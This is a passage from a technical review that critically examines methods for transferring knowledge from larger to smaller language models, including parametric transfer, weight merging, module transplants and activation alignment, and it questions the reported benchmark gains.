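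If Seeking moves specific knowledge, weights chosen for one subject should help with that subject more than with others. Zhong and colleagues tested this by choosing the donor weights with one dataset and training and testing the recipient on another. Weights chosen with the matching dataset gave the best score on six of seven measures. The effect was clearest for maths without worked examples, where weights chosen with maths problems gave 25.30, compared with 23.78 to 24.11 for weights chosen with other datasets.

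On MMLU without worked examples, the mismatched weights, chosen with open-ended conversations about everyday requests, still gave a score of 49.03. That is 1.26 points above the plain adapter, or nearly four-fifths of the gain from weights chosen with MMLU's own exam questions, which cover subjects such as law and anatomy.

A block cut at random did nearly as well as one chosen by sensitivity. The LLaMA averages were:

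| Donor weights put into the 7B adapter | From the 13B donor | From the 30B donor |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain adapter) | 27.00 | 27.00 |
| Single weights, random | 27.06 | 27.12 |
| Single weights, most sensitive | 27.27 | 27.36 |
| Block, random | 27.83 | 28.11 |
| Block, most sensitive | 28.22 | 28.63 |

With either donor, the random block gives 68% of the full gain, so locating the knowledge accounts for about a third of that gain. Picking single weights from all over a donor matrix and packing them into a smaller one brings almost no gain, even when they are the most sensitive weights. Zhong and colleagues take this as a sign that knowledge depends on the structure of the matrix. That fits the key-value picture, since a neuron's key only works as a whole vector.

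The effect of changing the adapter's rank is harder to reconcile with the knowledge account. Raising the rank from 16 to 64 carries over four times as many directions from each donor block, which should bring more facts. But the average only rose from 28.22 to 28.27 with the 13B donor, and it fell from 28.63 to 28.60 with the 30B donor. A rank of 4 was enough for most of the gain.

### Putting the weights in without training

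Tan and colleagues tested Seeking's extracted weights without training. They added the weights directly to Llama-2 7B Chat, leaving out the subtraction that cancels them. If the weights held usable knowledge, some of it should have shown up in the scores. Instead, MMLU fell from 44.20 to 38.50 and GSM8K from 16.07 to 7.28. HumanEval and MBPP, which test writing short Python programs, fell from 14.05 to 0.61 and from 17.80 to zero.

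Part of the damage comes from the size of the added values. Fine-tuning the base Llama-2 models into chat models changed their weights by no more than about 0.002, according to Tan and colleagues. The values that Seeking extracted were often above 0.005, and the largest was 1.12. Adding values that large can flip the sign of a recipient weight.

The paper's own method, LaTen (short for "locate-then-align"), converts the donor's neurons before adding them. It picks the 32 donor layers with the highest neuron scores and transfers about 10% of the neurons in each, from both the attention and feed-forward parts. A hypernetwork (a small network that outputs weights for another network) then turns each donor vector of 5,120 entries into one of 4,096. LaTen adds the result directly to the recipient's weights.

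Tan and colleagues train the hypernetwork by adding its output to the recipient, measuring the recipient's loss on 16 training examples, and adjusting the hypernetwork to reduce that loss. A penalty keeps the added values close to zero. Training takes only two to eight steps, depending on the benchmark. At test time, they use one new example to select the donor neurons, and the hypernetwork converts them without further training of the recipient.

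| Test | 7B recipient, unchanged | 7B recipient with LaTen | 13B donor |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 44.20 | 44.40 | 52.90 |
| GSM8K | 16.07 | 20.47 | 20.55 |
| HumanEval | 14.05 | 14.63 | 18.75 |
| MBPP | 17.80 | 18.20 | 19.20 |

LaTen does no harm, which is an improvement on direct injection. The GSM8K gain is large and brings the recipient level with its donor, while three kinds of distillation on the same 80 examples each reached only 16.60. The other gains are tiny. HumanEval has 164 problems, so 0.58 points is about one more solved problem. On MMLU, the test closest to domain knowledge, the recipient closed 0.20 points of an 8.70-point gap. The average gain is 1.40 points, not the 1.86 that Tan and colleagues state.

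The GSM8K result has not held up elsewhere either. With Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, LaTen raised a 1.5B recipient's GSM8K score from 62.02 to 62.32, while the 3B donor scored 73.24. Tan and colleagues also say they needed several experiments to find the best stopping point, because the training has no clear minimum. Choosing the best of a handful of training steps can easily produce one good score by luck.

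There is another reason to doubt that LaTen's gains come from transfer. The hypernetwork learns from the recipient's loss, so it could learn to produce a generally helpful change regardless of which donor neurons it receives. Feeding it random numbers instead of donor neurons would show whether the donor matters, but the published results don't include this test.

### An adapter made from the recipient's own weights

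Tan and colleagues ran the corresponding control for Seeking, and its result is the most damaging one for the method. They tested whether the best starting point for an adapter comes from another model or from the recipient itself.

Meng, Wang and Zhang (2024), in *PiSSA*, had already shown how to build the second kind. (Fanxu Meng, the lead author, is not the Meng who developed causal tracing.) PiSSA applies SVD to the recipient's own matrix, puts the largest pieces into a trainable adapter, and freezes the rest. The frozen part and the adapter add up to the original matrix, so the recipient starts unchanged. This is the same method as Seeking, but it uses the recipient's matrix instead of the donor's block, so there is no second model to transfer anything from.

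The scores below are for Llama-2 7B Chat after training on the same examples, 300 for MBPP and 1,000 for each of the other tests. Each adapter score is the mean of three runs.

| Adapter starts from | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adapter, untrained | 44.20 | 16.07 | 14.05 | 17.80 |
| Random numbers | 49.73 | 26.51 | 14.22 | 15.60 |
| The 13B donor (Seeking) | 49.60 | 28.23 | 15.44 | 20.60 |
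| The recipient itself (PiSSA) | 49.77 | 29.32 | 16.26 | 21.40 |

PiSSA scores highest on all four tests, beating Seeking by an average of 0.72 points. That lead is small, and on MMLU it is too small to mean much. Even so, the results don't show that the donor contributed knowledge, because Seeking would need to be clearly ahead for that.

On MMLU, the benchmark that matters most for knowledge patching, the three adapters scored within 0.17 points of each other, and the donor's scored lowest. The whole gain of about 5.5 points came from training that had nothing to do with the donor. That training probably didn't teach the recipient much medicine or law, since its thousand questions covered 57 subjects, or about 18 questions each. The recipient probably learned to handle the questions better and to use what it already knew.

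On the other three tests, Seeking and PiSSA both beat the random start, so something about the starting point does matter. Meng, Wang and Zhang explain PiSSA's advantage by how LoRA training begins. A standard adapter starts with one matrix of random numbers and one of zeros, which makes the early updates small and poorly directed, so training wastes time near its starting point. PiSSA starts with the most important directions in the model's weights. When Meng, Wang and Zhang trained Llama-2 7B on 100,000 maths examples, it scored 53.07 on GSM8K with PiSSA and 42.30 with standard LoRA.

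Later work suggests that even those directions may not matter much. Zhang, Li and colleagues argue in *The Primacy of Magnitude in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2025) that PiSSA works because its starting numbers are large, which makes the weight updates large too. In the 3 × 0.2 example, a bigger first factor turns the same training step into a bigger change. They replaced PiSSA's directions with fixed sine waves, which contain no knowledge from any model, and took only the overall scale from the pretrained weights. At rank 16, Llama-2 7B scored 40.32 on GSM8K with the sine waves, 37.68 with PiSSA and 31.51 with standard LoRA. At rank 128, the sine waves and PiSSA were about equal.

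A higher learning rate also produces larger updates, and it is easy to change without any donor. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) tuned the learning rate separately for standard LoRA and nine variants, including PiSSA, on models that included Llama-2 7B and 13B. At their best learning rates, all the methods performed within 1–2% of each other. In one test, PiSSA's best rate was about a tenth of standard LoRA's, so comparing the two at a single rate can favour either method. Zhong and colleagues trained all their adapters at the same rate.

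Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues tested adapters made from a donor's weights, so it is still an inference that Seeking's lead over plain LoRA would disappear with tuning. One piece of evidence against it is that Zhong and colleagues got worse results when they filled both adapter matrices with random numbers instead of the sensitive donor blocks. But if the random numbers were on a different scale from the donor's weights, the worse results could be due to scale rather than the missing donor knowledge.

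Size might explain why isolated weights were useless. Packing scattered weights into a new matrix breaks up the original matrix's regularities and spreads its total size over more pieces. For example, a matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 0) has singular values of 1.41 and 0. Rearranging the same four numbers into rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives singular values of 1 and 1, so the largest piece is smaller. An adapter built from the first 16 pieces of a scrambled matrix would start smaller and learn more slowly, whether or not the original matrix held any facts.

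### Donors that know far more

If the donor's weights carry its abilities, a much better donor should produce a better recipient. Tan and colleagues tested this with CodeLlama and WizardCoder, two 13B versions of Llama-2 further trained on large amounts of code.

| Donor | Donor's HumanEval | Recipient's HumanEval | Donor's MBPP | Recipient's MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 13B Chat | 18.75 | 15.44 | 19.20 | 20.60 |
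| CodeLlama 13B Python | 47.56 | 16.05 | 37.80 | 21.40 |
| WizardCoder 13B Python | 56.71 | 15.04 | 41.60 | 19.80 |
| None (PiSSA) | – | 16.26 | – | 21.40 |

WizardCoder solves three times as many HumanEval problems as Llama-2 13B, but the recipient did slightly worse with WizardCoder as its donor. CodeLlama gave a gain of less than one point on each test and still didn't beat PiSSA, which had no donor. Stronger donors didn't reliably help with LaTen either. Whichever code model was the donor, the recipient scored 14.02 on HumanEval, just below where it had started.

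On maths, the stronger donor produced a worse recipient. WizardMath, a 13B model trained for mathematical reasoning, scores 53.15 on GSM8K, against 20.55 for Llama-2 13B. With WizardMath as the donor, the recipient scored 24.52 using Seeking, which is 3.71 points lower than with Llama-2 13B and 1.99 lower than with a random start.

Tan and colleagues read this as incompatibility between the models. The reason could be simpler, at least for Seeking. Fine-tuning tends to make small changes to large weight matrices, and Seeking keeps only the 16 largest pieces of each block. Those pieces may be nearly the same before and after fine-tuning, in which case Seeking discards most of what makes WizardCoder good at code. Either way, the result is bad for patching, because a hospital that trained a large model on drug interactions would want that added knowledge to reach the small one.

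### Why the same numbers mean different things in two models

In the first section's toy model, a copied neuron failed because the recipient had two coordinates swapped. The differences between real models are more complicated, and a rotation describes them better.

Suppose a donor's hidden states have two coordinates, with fluconazole at (1, 0) and terbinafine at (0, 1). A neuron with key (1, −1) gives a dot product of 1 for fluconazole and −1 for terbinafine, so it is active only for fluconazole. Now suppose the recipient's hidden states are the same but rotated by about 37 degrees, which puts fluconazole at (0.8, 0.6) and terbinafine at (−0.6, 0.8). The two drugs are still at right angles and just as easy to tell apart.

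If we copy the key into the small model unchanged, its dot product with fluconazole is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, so the neuron responds at a fifth of its proper strength.

Turning the key along with everything else fixes this. The rotated key is (1.4, −0.2), and its dot product with the recipient's fluconazole is 1.4 × 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 1, as in the donor. For any rotation *R*,

$$(Rk)\cdot(Rx)=k\cdot x$$

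The same equation explains why two models end up with different coordinates. Rotating all of a model's vectors together leaves their dot products unchanged, so the answers stay the same too. Training rewards only the answers, so it doesn't favor any one orientation. The order of the neurons within a layer is just as arbitrary, so there is little reason to expect a rectangular block of a matrix to hold one subject.

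Finding *R* for two real models is much harder than in this example, because a map from 5,120 coordinates to 4,096 has to lose some information. Tan and colleagues tried one reasonable candidate, the linear map that best turns the donor's token embeddings into the recipient's. Several of the transfers that used it were among those that dropped MMLU to 22.95, perhaps because a map fitted to the token embeddings may not fit the model's activations twenty layers later.

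Even a perfect map would not rescue these methods, because direct injection and LaTen add the donor's numbers to neurons that the recipient is already using. Suppose the recipient has a neuron with key *k* and value *v*, and a converted donor neuron has key *k*′ and value *v*′. Adding them gives one neuron that computes

$$f\big((k+k')\cdot x\big)\,(v+v')$$

and not the two separate terms that would preserve both memories. If *v* used to favour "aspirin" and *v*′ favours "CYP2C9", the merged neuron promotes both words whenever either key finds a match. Attaching the donor's neuron as an extra one would avoid this, at the price of a slightly larger recipient.

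### Measuring how different the models are

Tan and colleagues measured the mismatch with centered kernel alignment, or CKA, which compares two models without comparing their coordinates. It works in three steps:

1. Run both models on the same texts (they used 200 from Wikipedia) and record the output of the part to be compared. Subtract the average output from each.
2. Within each model, take the dot product of every pair of outputs. This gives a table *K* for one model and *L* for the other, each showing which texts that model treats as similar.
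3. Compare the two tables:

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{ij}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij}K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij}L_{ij}^2}}$$

The result is 1 if the tables have the same pattern and close to 0 if they have nothing in common. The models can have different widths, since both tables have one row and one column per text.

The similarity between Llama-2 7B and 13B was low, especially in the attention layers. It was higher for the feed-forward matrix that holds the keys, perhaps because both models detect similar patterns in text. Tan and colleagues give these results only as a plot.

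CKA would be exactly 1 for the two models in the rotation example, because rotating every vector doesn't change their dot products. A low value therefore suggests that corresponding parts of the two models do different jobs, which no rotation of coordinates can fix. That is plausible for models with 32 and 40 layers, which have to divide up the work differently. However, *Beyond Neural Incompatibility* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that, by the same measure, the outputs of whole layers are highly similar in the two models, so the mismatch seems to lie more in the weights than in the hidden states they produce.

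Tan and colleagues also compared each adapter's starting weights with the recipient's own. The average similarity was about zero for Seeking and higher for PiSSA, which they suggest is why PiSSA does better. Two unrelated matrices of this size would probably have a similarity near zero, so the measurement mostly confirms that the donor uses different coordinates from the recipient. The sine waves that Zhang and colleagues used presumably have no similarity to the recipient's weights either, but they worked as well as PiSSA.

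### What is left of the first claim

Seeking is a workable way to initialize an adapter. In Tan and colleagues' tests, it beat random initialization by 1.2 to 5 points on maths and both code benchmarks. But anyone who has the recipient model can do at least as well by initializing the adapter from that model's own weights, without loading a 13B model.

The best remaining evidence for transfer is that donor weights work better when they are matched to the task. PiSSA can't explain this advantage because it doesn't use the task to choose its starting weights. But the advantage was clear only for maths, where it was at least 1.2 points, and the WizardMath result makes it hard to believe that the donor's skill at maths was the cause. Repeating the matching test with starting weights of equal size would help to settle whether the advantage comes from transfer.

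None of these experiments checked whether the recipient had learned a particular fact that the donor knew. A few facts may have transferred without showing in the averages, but there is no good reason to expect this, because the donor's weights cancel at the start of Seeking's training.

The negative result is also limited. Tan and colleagues tested Seeking, LaTen and a set of simple ways to shrink a matrix, mostly on one pair of models, though their subtitle calls the gap "unbridgeable". Zhong and colleagues covered LLaMA models from 7B to 70B, and the only test outside that family was the small Qwen2.5 pair on maths. A hypernetwork that trains for at most eight steps is a weak attempt at a map between two models, so its failure is little evidence of what a better one could do.

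## Mixing in a small share of the large model's weights

In the summer of 2026, a group led from the University of Science and Technology of China reported results that seem to contradict the failures in the previous section. They cut a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 donor down to the shape of a 3-billion-parameter recipient, then averaged the two sets of weights, with the donor making up 1% to 10% of the mixture. They did no training or space matching. The recipient's average score over 16 benchmarks rose from 55.5 to 60.6, and on one benchmark it scored higher than its donor.

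### Intersection-Merge

Fan, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Heterogeneous LLM Merging*, began with the crudest possible cut, which they call Intersection-Merge:

1. Keep the donor's first layers, as many as the recipient has (36 for Qwen2.5-3B), and discard the rest.
2. In each remaining matrix, keep only the leading rows and columns, up to the recipient's size.
3. Average the result, $T(\theta_L)$, with the recipient's weights $\theta_S$:

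$$\theta=(1-\mu)\,\theta_S+\mu\,T(\theta_L)$$

The number μ is the injection ratio, the donor's share of the average. Fan and colleagues tried ratios from 0.01 to 0.05.

The 32B donor solves 90.1% of GSM8K's maths problems, but only 1.1% after it is cut to the shape of the 14B model. Mixing in larger shares of the cut donor also damages the 14B model, whose score fell from 87.8% on its own to 81.7% with a 10% share, 21.8% with 20% and 2.2% with 30%. This fits the neural incompatibility that Tan and colleagues described. The new claim is that a share too small to do this damage can help the smaller model.

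How much mixing helps depends on how one picks the ratio. For each benchmark, Fan and colleagues report the best score from the five ratios. They describe this as selection by validation performance, but they select using the same scores they report. The table compares their averages with the best average that any single ratio achieved.

| Donor and recipient | Recipient unchanged | Best single ratio | Best ratio for each benchmark |
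|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B into 3B | 54.59 | 55.54 | 57.16 |
| Qwen2.5 32B into 14B | 70.45 | 70.86 | 71.61 |
| Qwen3 32B into 14B | 75.15 | 75.58 | 75.91 |
| Qwen3 8B into 4B | 62.77 | 62.92 | 63.69 |

A hospital would install one model with one ratio, so the third column is the relevant one. No gain in that column reaches a full point. For the 3B recipient, taking the worst of the five ratios on each benchmark gives a score of 53.36, below the unchanged model. On MMLU, the best of the five ratios changed the four recipients' scores by only +0.18, −0.06, −0.06 and +0.86 points.

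Gains of this size are normal for merging, even in easier cases. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, merged up to twelve fine-tuned versions of the same base model, which are easier to merge because they have identical shapes and a common origin. Of the six merging methods tested, only the simplest reliably beat the base model, generally by less than 1%.

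### How much of a fact survives at 5%

Averaging weakens a stored association far more than the injection ratio suggests. Suppose we transfer neuron 1 from the first section's toy model, which has key (1, −1, 0, 0) and value (0, 0, 3, 0). In the best case, the two models share coordinates and the neuron lands in a slot where the recipient has only zeros.

With a ratio of 0.05, the key and the value both shrink to a twentieth. After "fluconazole inhibits", the activation is 0.075 instead of 1.5, and the value's entry is 0.15 instead of 3. The push towards CYP2C9 is 0.075 × 0.15 = 0.011, where the donor had 4.5. In general, the merged neuron adds

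$$f(\mu k'\cdot x)\,\mu v'=\mu^2 f(k'\cdot x)\,v'$$

which is 1/400 of the original strength. Qwen's feed-forward layers use a second input vector per neuron, and shrinking that as well leaves about 1/8,000 or less.

Real slots are not empty, so mixing also has larger effects. The recipient's key now triggers a twentieth of the donor's value, and the donor's key slightly changes when the recipient's own value is triggered. Neither effect reproduces the donor's association, which needs the donor's key and value together. Many small changes across 36 layers could still add up to something useful, but they are unlikely to add up to knowledge of a single drug interaction.

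### Activation-Prune-Merge

Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Knowledge Transfer Across Model Scales through Activation-Guided Pruning*, kept the averaging formula and replaced the fixed cut with one that depends on the task. Their method, Activation-Prune-Merge, has three steps:

1. Run the donor on sample questions from a benchmark and measure how strongly each part responds. A part *u* (a layer, a hidden coordinate, an attention head or a neuron) gets the score

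$$s_u=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{x}\sum_{t}\lVert g_u(x,t)\rVert$$

where $g_u(x,t)$ is its activation at token *t* of text *x*, and *Z* is the number of tokens counted.

2. Keep the highest-scoring parts, up to the recipient's size. The same hidden coordinates apply throughout the model, while each layer has its own choice of heads and neurons. For the layers there are three options: the first 36, 36 at even intervals, or the 36 with the largest outputs.
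3. Arrange the kept parts in their original order and average them into the recipient, with a ratio below 0.10.

Each neuron keeps its own key and value, which Seeking's separate windows did not guarantee. But the score doesn't depend on the right answer, so a neuron that is strongly active on every text will rank high for every task, even if it helps with none of them.

The table shows nine of the 16 benchmarks for the 32B donor and the 3B recipient.

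| Benchmark | Recipient unchanged | Intersection-Merge | Activation-Prune-Merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 64.3 | 74.4 | 82.3 |
| QNLI | 52.3 | 55.3 | 65.7 |
| MNLI | 46.0 | 53.3 | 57.0 |
| BoolQ | 70.8 | 72.7 | 79.2 |
| GSM8K | 65.7 | 72.2 | 72.4 |
| BBH | 43.6 | 45.6 | 49.9 |
| MMLU | 45.0 | 45.0 | 45.6 |
| ARC | 39.4 | 39.9 | 39.9 |
| HellaSwag | 67.9 | 67.1 | 67.6 |
| Average of all 16 | 55.5 | 57.8 | 60.6 |

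The tests in the first four rows account for about three-fifths of the total gain. Each gives the model a text and two or three possible answers. RTE and MNLI ask whether one sentence follows from another, QNLI asks whether a sentence answers a question, and BoolQ asks yes-or-no questions about a passage. The prompt contains most of the information the model needs.

MMLU and ARC, a school science exam, require the model to supply the facts itself, and scores on them rose by 0.6 and 0.5 points. The whole 32B donor scored 76.2 on MMLU in the Intersection-Merge tests, so Activation-Prune-Merge closed about 2% of a 31-point gap. If "knowledge" means stored facts, these two rows are the most direct evidence in the table, and they show hardly any transfer.

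### The injection ratio

Fan and colleagues varied the ratio on the four tests with the largest gains. (Their tables differ by up to 0.8 points on the unchanged recipient.)

| Donor's share | RTE | QNLI | MNLI | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.5 | 52.9 | 46.1 | 70.7 |
| 1% | 70.4 | 53.2 | 50.5 | 71.4 |
| 3% | 79.8 | 57.4 | 55.4 | 76.7 |
| 5% | 82.3 | 65.7 | 57.0 | 79.2 |
| 8% | 73.3 | 73.9 | 52.2 | 77.9 |
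| 10% | 59.2 | 52.1 | 45.7 | 75.2 |
| 15% | 52.7 | 52.5 | 35.6 | 55.7 |
| Whole donor | 80.9 | 84.2 | 66.9 | 89.0 |

At 10%, three of the four scores are below the unchanged recipient's. QNLI drops nearly 22 points between 8% and 10%, to near chance. QNLI scores highest at 8%, but RTE has already lost half of its gain by then, so no single ratio is best for both.

The merged model scores only slightly higher than its donor on RTE. The scores are consistent with 228 and 224 correct answers out of 277, the size of RTE's standard development set. Even a tie would be odd if the gain were a copy of the donor's ability, since the recipient received only a twentieth of a badly damaged donor. It seems more plausible that the recipient could already do most of the task and that the mixture removed something interfering with its performance.

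Fan and colleagues also injected two donors in sequence, first the 32B model and then the 14B, each at 2%. The average over seven tests rose from 64.3 to 68.2 and then to 69.9. They take this as a sign that a merged model can keep improving with more donors. But doubling the 32B donor's share to 4% gave better results than adding the second donor on all four tests in the table above. On RTE, for example, the score was 81.6 with the doubled share and 80.1 with two donors.

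### No single model scored 60.6

The average of 60.6 combines scores from different models, because each benchmark had its own slice of the donor and the mixing ratio also varied. The RTE, QNLI, MNLI and BoolQ scores come from a ratio of 5%. The score on BBH, a collection of 27 reasoning tasks, comes from a ratio of 2% and equals the best score from eight slices, whose scores ranged from 48.3 to 49.9.

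On QNLI, Fan and colleagues also tried nine variants of the method at the same 5% ratio. The variants averaged 56.9 with randomly chosen sample questions and 58.5 with questions the donor had answered correctly. The average gain was therefore about 4 to 6 points, less than half of the 13.4 in the main results. The paper gives no rule for choosing among the variants or the ratios.

Using more sample questions to choose the slices did not help either. Slices chosen with 25 questions averaged 59.6 on QNLI, and slices chosen with 1,000 averaged 57.3. If large activations showed where the donor stores an ability, using more questions should have located it more precisely.

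Fan and colleagues kept the questions used for measuring activations separate from the test questions, but they had no third set for choosing the ratio and the variant. A third set matters because a change chosen for its high score on one set of questions may not help on others. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026), researchers drew 300 random weight changes for each of 18 models and kept the 20 that scored highest on one set of questions. On fresh GSM8K questions, only a fifth of those 20 still improved the model on average.

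### Did knowledge move?

If a slice carries knowledge of a task, a slice chosen using that task should improve performance on it more than a slice chosen using a different task. Fan and colleagues tested this on eight BBH tasks where the recipient was far behind its donor, using a ratio of 2% throughout.

| Weights mixed into the recipient | Average on the eight tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 27.3 |
| Intersection-Merge slice | 32.1 |
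| Slice chosen with a different task | 40.6 |
| Slice chosen with the same task | 42.7 |
| (Whole donor, for comparison) | 89.6 |

Matching the slice to the task adds 2.1 points. Fan and colleagues checked that this wasn't luck by reassigning the slices to the tasks in all 40,320 possible ways. Only 0.28% of the assignments gave an advantage as large, so the choice of task has a real effect. But a slice chosen with the wrong task still brings 13.3 of the 15.4 points, or 86% of the gain, so most of the improvement is not specific to the task.

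Results on "Formal fallacies", one of the eight tasks, suggest that the matched slice might help the recipient give answers in the expected form. The task asks whether an argument is valid or invalid, so guessing would score about 50%. The unchanged recipient scored 14.4%, which is possible only if it often failed to give either answer in a form that the scoring program accepts. With the matched slice it scored 55.6%, the largest gain on any of the eight tasks. A model can make that jump by learning to say "valid" or "invalid", without getting any better at logic.

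A shift in answer preference can also produce large gains, even when the model already answers in the right format. Suppose a model gives "yes" a lead of 3 and 4 points over "no" on two questions where "yes" is right, and a lead of 1 and 2 points on two questions where "no" is right. It answers "yes" every time and gets half of them right. Subtracting 2.5 from every lead makes all four answers right. The model could already tell the two kinds of question apart, and the subtraction only removed a constant bias toward "yes". This could happen on QNLI, where the unchanged recipient scores 52%.

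In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) showed that such shifts, combined with voting, can raise a domain score by 14 points without any new domain knowledge. They froze a 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, and added a fixed random number to the score of each vocabulary token. They drew 1,000 such sets of numbers, kept the 50 that did best on a small validation set, and let these 50 versions vote. The score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose from 63.3 to 81.3. On a chemistry test it rose from 28.6 to 42.7, and they note that this variant predicted the most common type of reaction more often. The voting accounts for much of these gains, and a merged model answers only once, so the result doesn't fully explain Fan and colleagues' scores.

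Dufour and colleagues were replying to *Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026), which found that random changes to a model's weights can raise its scores, even without a donor model. In tests of Qwen2.5 models from 0.5B to 32B, random changes often helped the large models but rarely helped the small ones. Gan and Isola attribute the gains partly to better reasoning and partly to better formatting.

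Any merging experiment therefore needs a comparison with noise. The Intersection-Merge paper has one, on six benchmarks. At a ratio of 2%, Fan and colleagues compared the donor's slice with random noise of matched size:

- On GSM8K, noise raised the score from 65.7 to 68.1 and the donor raised it to 70.3, so noise alone gave about half of the gain.
- On RTE, noise raised the score from 64.3 to 65.7 and the donor raised it to 72.6.
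- On MMLU, the score was 45.0 with noise and 45.1 with the donor.

Just scaling the recipient's own weights did little on any of the six. The RTE result is hard to explain as noise, so the donor's weights have an effect that random numbers don't, though they may still not carry knowledge. For example, the average includes the normalisation weights, which control the scale of each hidden coordinate. If these are systematically larger or smaller in the donor, mixing them in shifts the recipient's scales in the same direction, whereas random noise raises some and lowers others.

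Testing a shuffled donor would distinguish between the two explanations. Shuffling the numbers within each matrix keeps their size and distribution but destroys any stored association. If the shuffled slice worked as well as the real one, the donor's knowledge could not be the reason. Neither paper reports this test. The Activation-Prune-Merge paper, which has the larger gains, also reports no control using noise or a randomly chosen slice. A random slice would be especially informative because random blocks gave two-thirds of Seeking's gain.

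### Specialist donors

General-purpose donors are a weak test of domain transfer, because their extra knowledge is spread across many domains. *Exploring Heterogeneous Model Merging Approach for Complex Knowledge Transfer* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) used specialist donors instead. The recipient was again Qwen2.5-3B, but the four donors came from the newer Qwen3 family. They were a reranker, which sorts search results by relevance; an embedding model, which turns texts into vectors for search; a reward model, which scores the quality of answers; and a model that writes code. The mixing ratios ranged from 0.5% to 2.5%, and the recipient kept its own token embeddings.

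This time every donor had a noise control. The search scores range from 0 to 100 and are higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results.

| Donor's specialty | Recipient unchanged | Noise | Intersection-Merge | Activation-Prune-Merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reranking, 11 collections | 13.75 | 14.52 | 14.92 | 15.17 |
| Vectors for search, 11 collections | 11.61 | 11.78 | 12.06 | 12.21 |
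| Scoring answers | 76.83 | 76.25 | 77.41 | 77.41 |
| Code, three tests | 58.61 | 57.54 | 57.96 | 60.18 |

Each score comes from one fixed model, so these results are easier to trust than the 60.6. Activation-Prune-Merge beats noise in every row, but it improves on the unchanged recipient by only 0.6 to 1.6 points. In reranking, noise alone produces just over half of the gain. On HumanEval, one of the three code tests, the 1.22-point gain means two more problems solved out of 164. The paper doesn't report the donors' scores, so it is unclear how much of each specialist's lead the recipient gained.

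The most striking result is on TREC-COVID, a search test on medical literature, where the reranking score rose from 27.62 to 44.95 with Intersection-Merge and to 39.10 with Activation-Prune-Merge. However, noise also raised the score to 36.10, so these gains may not come from transferred domain knowledge. On Quora, a test of finding duplicate questions, the same Intersection-Merge model's score fell from 41.49 to 27.13.

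Fan and colleagues also report results using the best of five ratios for each search collection, with the same five available to both methods. The reranking average is then 18.00 for Intersection-Merge and 15.23 for noise. This is the paper's best evidence that the donor matters, but it is weakened because picking the best result favours a method whose scores vary widely, and Intersection-Merge's scores vary more than those of noise.

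In the reward-model test, the model compares two answers, and Fan and colleagues ran each comparison in both orders. Adding small random noise mostly changed which position the model favoured. Accuracy fell from 60.00 to 50.17 in the original order and rose from 64.10 to 72.88 in the swapped order. In the "chat" category, the model with noise scored higher than both merges.

Intersection-Merge with the code donor made the recipient slightly worse. That donor is a mixture of experts, so its feed-forward layers consist of many separate blocks, and only a few of them process any given token. Fan and colleagues suggest that extracting the leading rows and columns misses the relevant blocks, while selecting by activation finds them. This is plausible, but they did not test it separately. *Understanding Knowledge Transfer Mechanism in Heterogeneous MLLM Fusion* (2026) applies a related form of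 injection to models that also take images as input, and is relevant to the question of which kinds of knowledge transfer.

### Transplanting whole modules between related models

If two models have the same shape, a more drastic option is to replace whole weight matrices in one with the other's. Yoon, Yoo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond Learning* with two pairs of closely related models: Microsoft's Phi-3-mini and its update Phi-3.5-mini, and Google's Gemma-2-2B before and after instruction tuning. For each matrix, they measured how much the average size of its output on maths problems differed between the two models. They then took the 8 to 128 matrices with the largest differences and copied the better model's versions into the weaker model.

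The transplant reportedly doubled a Phi model's score and multiplied a Gemma model's by 2.33 on a test of 50 problems. The Phi model went from three correct answers to six, while the model that supplied the matrices got four. Those answers were limited to 32 tokens, about a sentence or two, which gives an advantage to a model that states its answer sooner, whatever its skill at maths. With a limit of 512 tokens, the Phi model improved from 18 correct answers to 20. The Gemma model improved from three to seven, while its instruction-tuned relative got 15.

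For each token limit, Yoon and colleagues report the best of five transplant sizes, chosen on the same 50 problems. They report no comparison with randomly chosen matrices, which matters because any matrix from an instruction-tuned model may transfer some of that model's behavior, such as putting the final answer in the required box.

These pairs also avoid the main difficulty of patching. Instruction tuning starts from the base model's weights, so the two Gemma models largely share their internal coordinates, and a copied matrix receives roughly the same input as it did in its original model. A donor and a recipient of different sizes have no such common starting point. *Transport and Merge* (2026) tries to compensate by matching neurons before combining weights. It compares the two models' activations on a small set of texts and uses optimal transport (a method for matching two collections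 with the least total mismatch) to work out which donor neurons correspond to which recipient neurons. The paper reports consistent gains over the unchanged recipient in low-resource languages and specialised domains. Fan and colleagues' slices, by contrast, place each donor neuron according to its position in the original order.

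## Carrying knowledge across as activations or converted adapters

Two models of different sizes can't swap weights directly, but if both process the same text, such as "fluconazole inhibits", the donor's hidden state can serve as a training target for the recipient. If a hospital has already trained a LoRA adapter for its large model and wants to use it on a small one, the adapter itself must be converted.

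### How SemAlign rebuilds a hidden state

SemAlign, which Gu and colleagues first posted in October 2025, gets around the difference in width by using something the two models share, their vocabulary. It works like this:

1. Score the donor's layers. For each layer, multiply the activations by the slope of the loss and add up the results. Choose a high-scoring layer.
2. Find the recipient layer at the same relative depth. Llama-2 13B has 40 layers and 7B has 32, so recipient layer 4 goes with donor layer 5, and layer 32 with layer 40.
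3. Convert the donor layer's hidden states into the recipient's coordinates.
4. Train only the paired recipient layer until its output points in the same direction as the converted hidden state.

A later revision trains several layers this way, one at a time.

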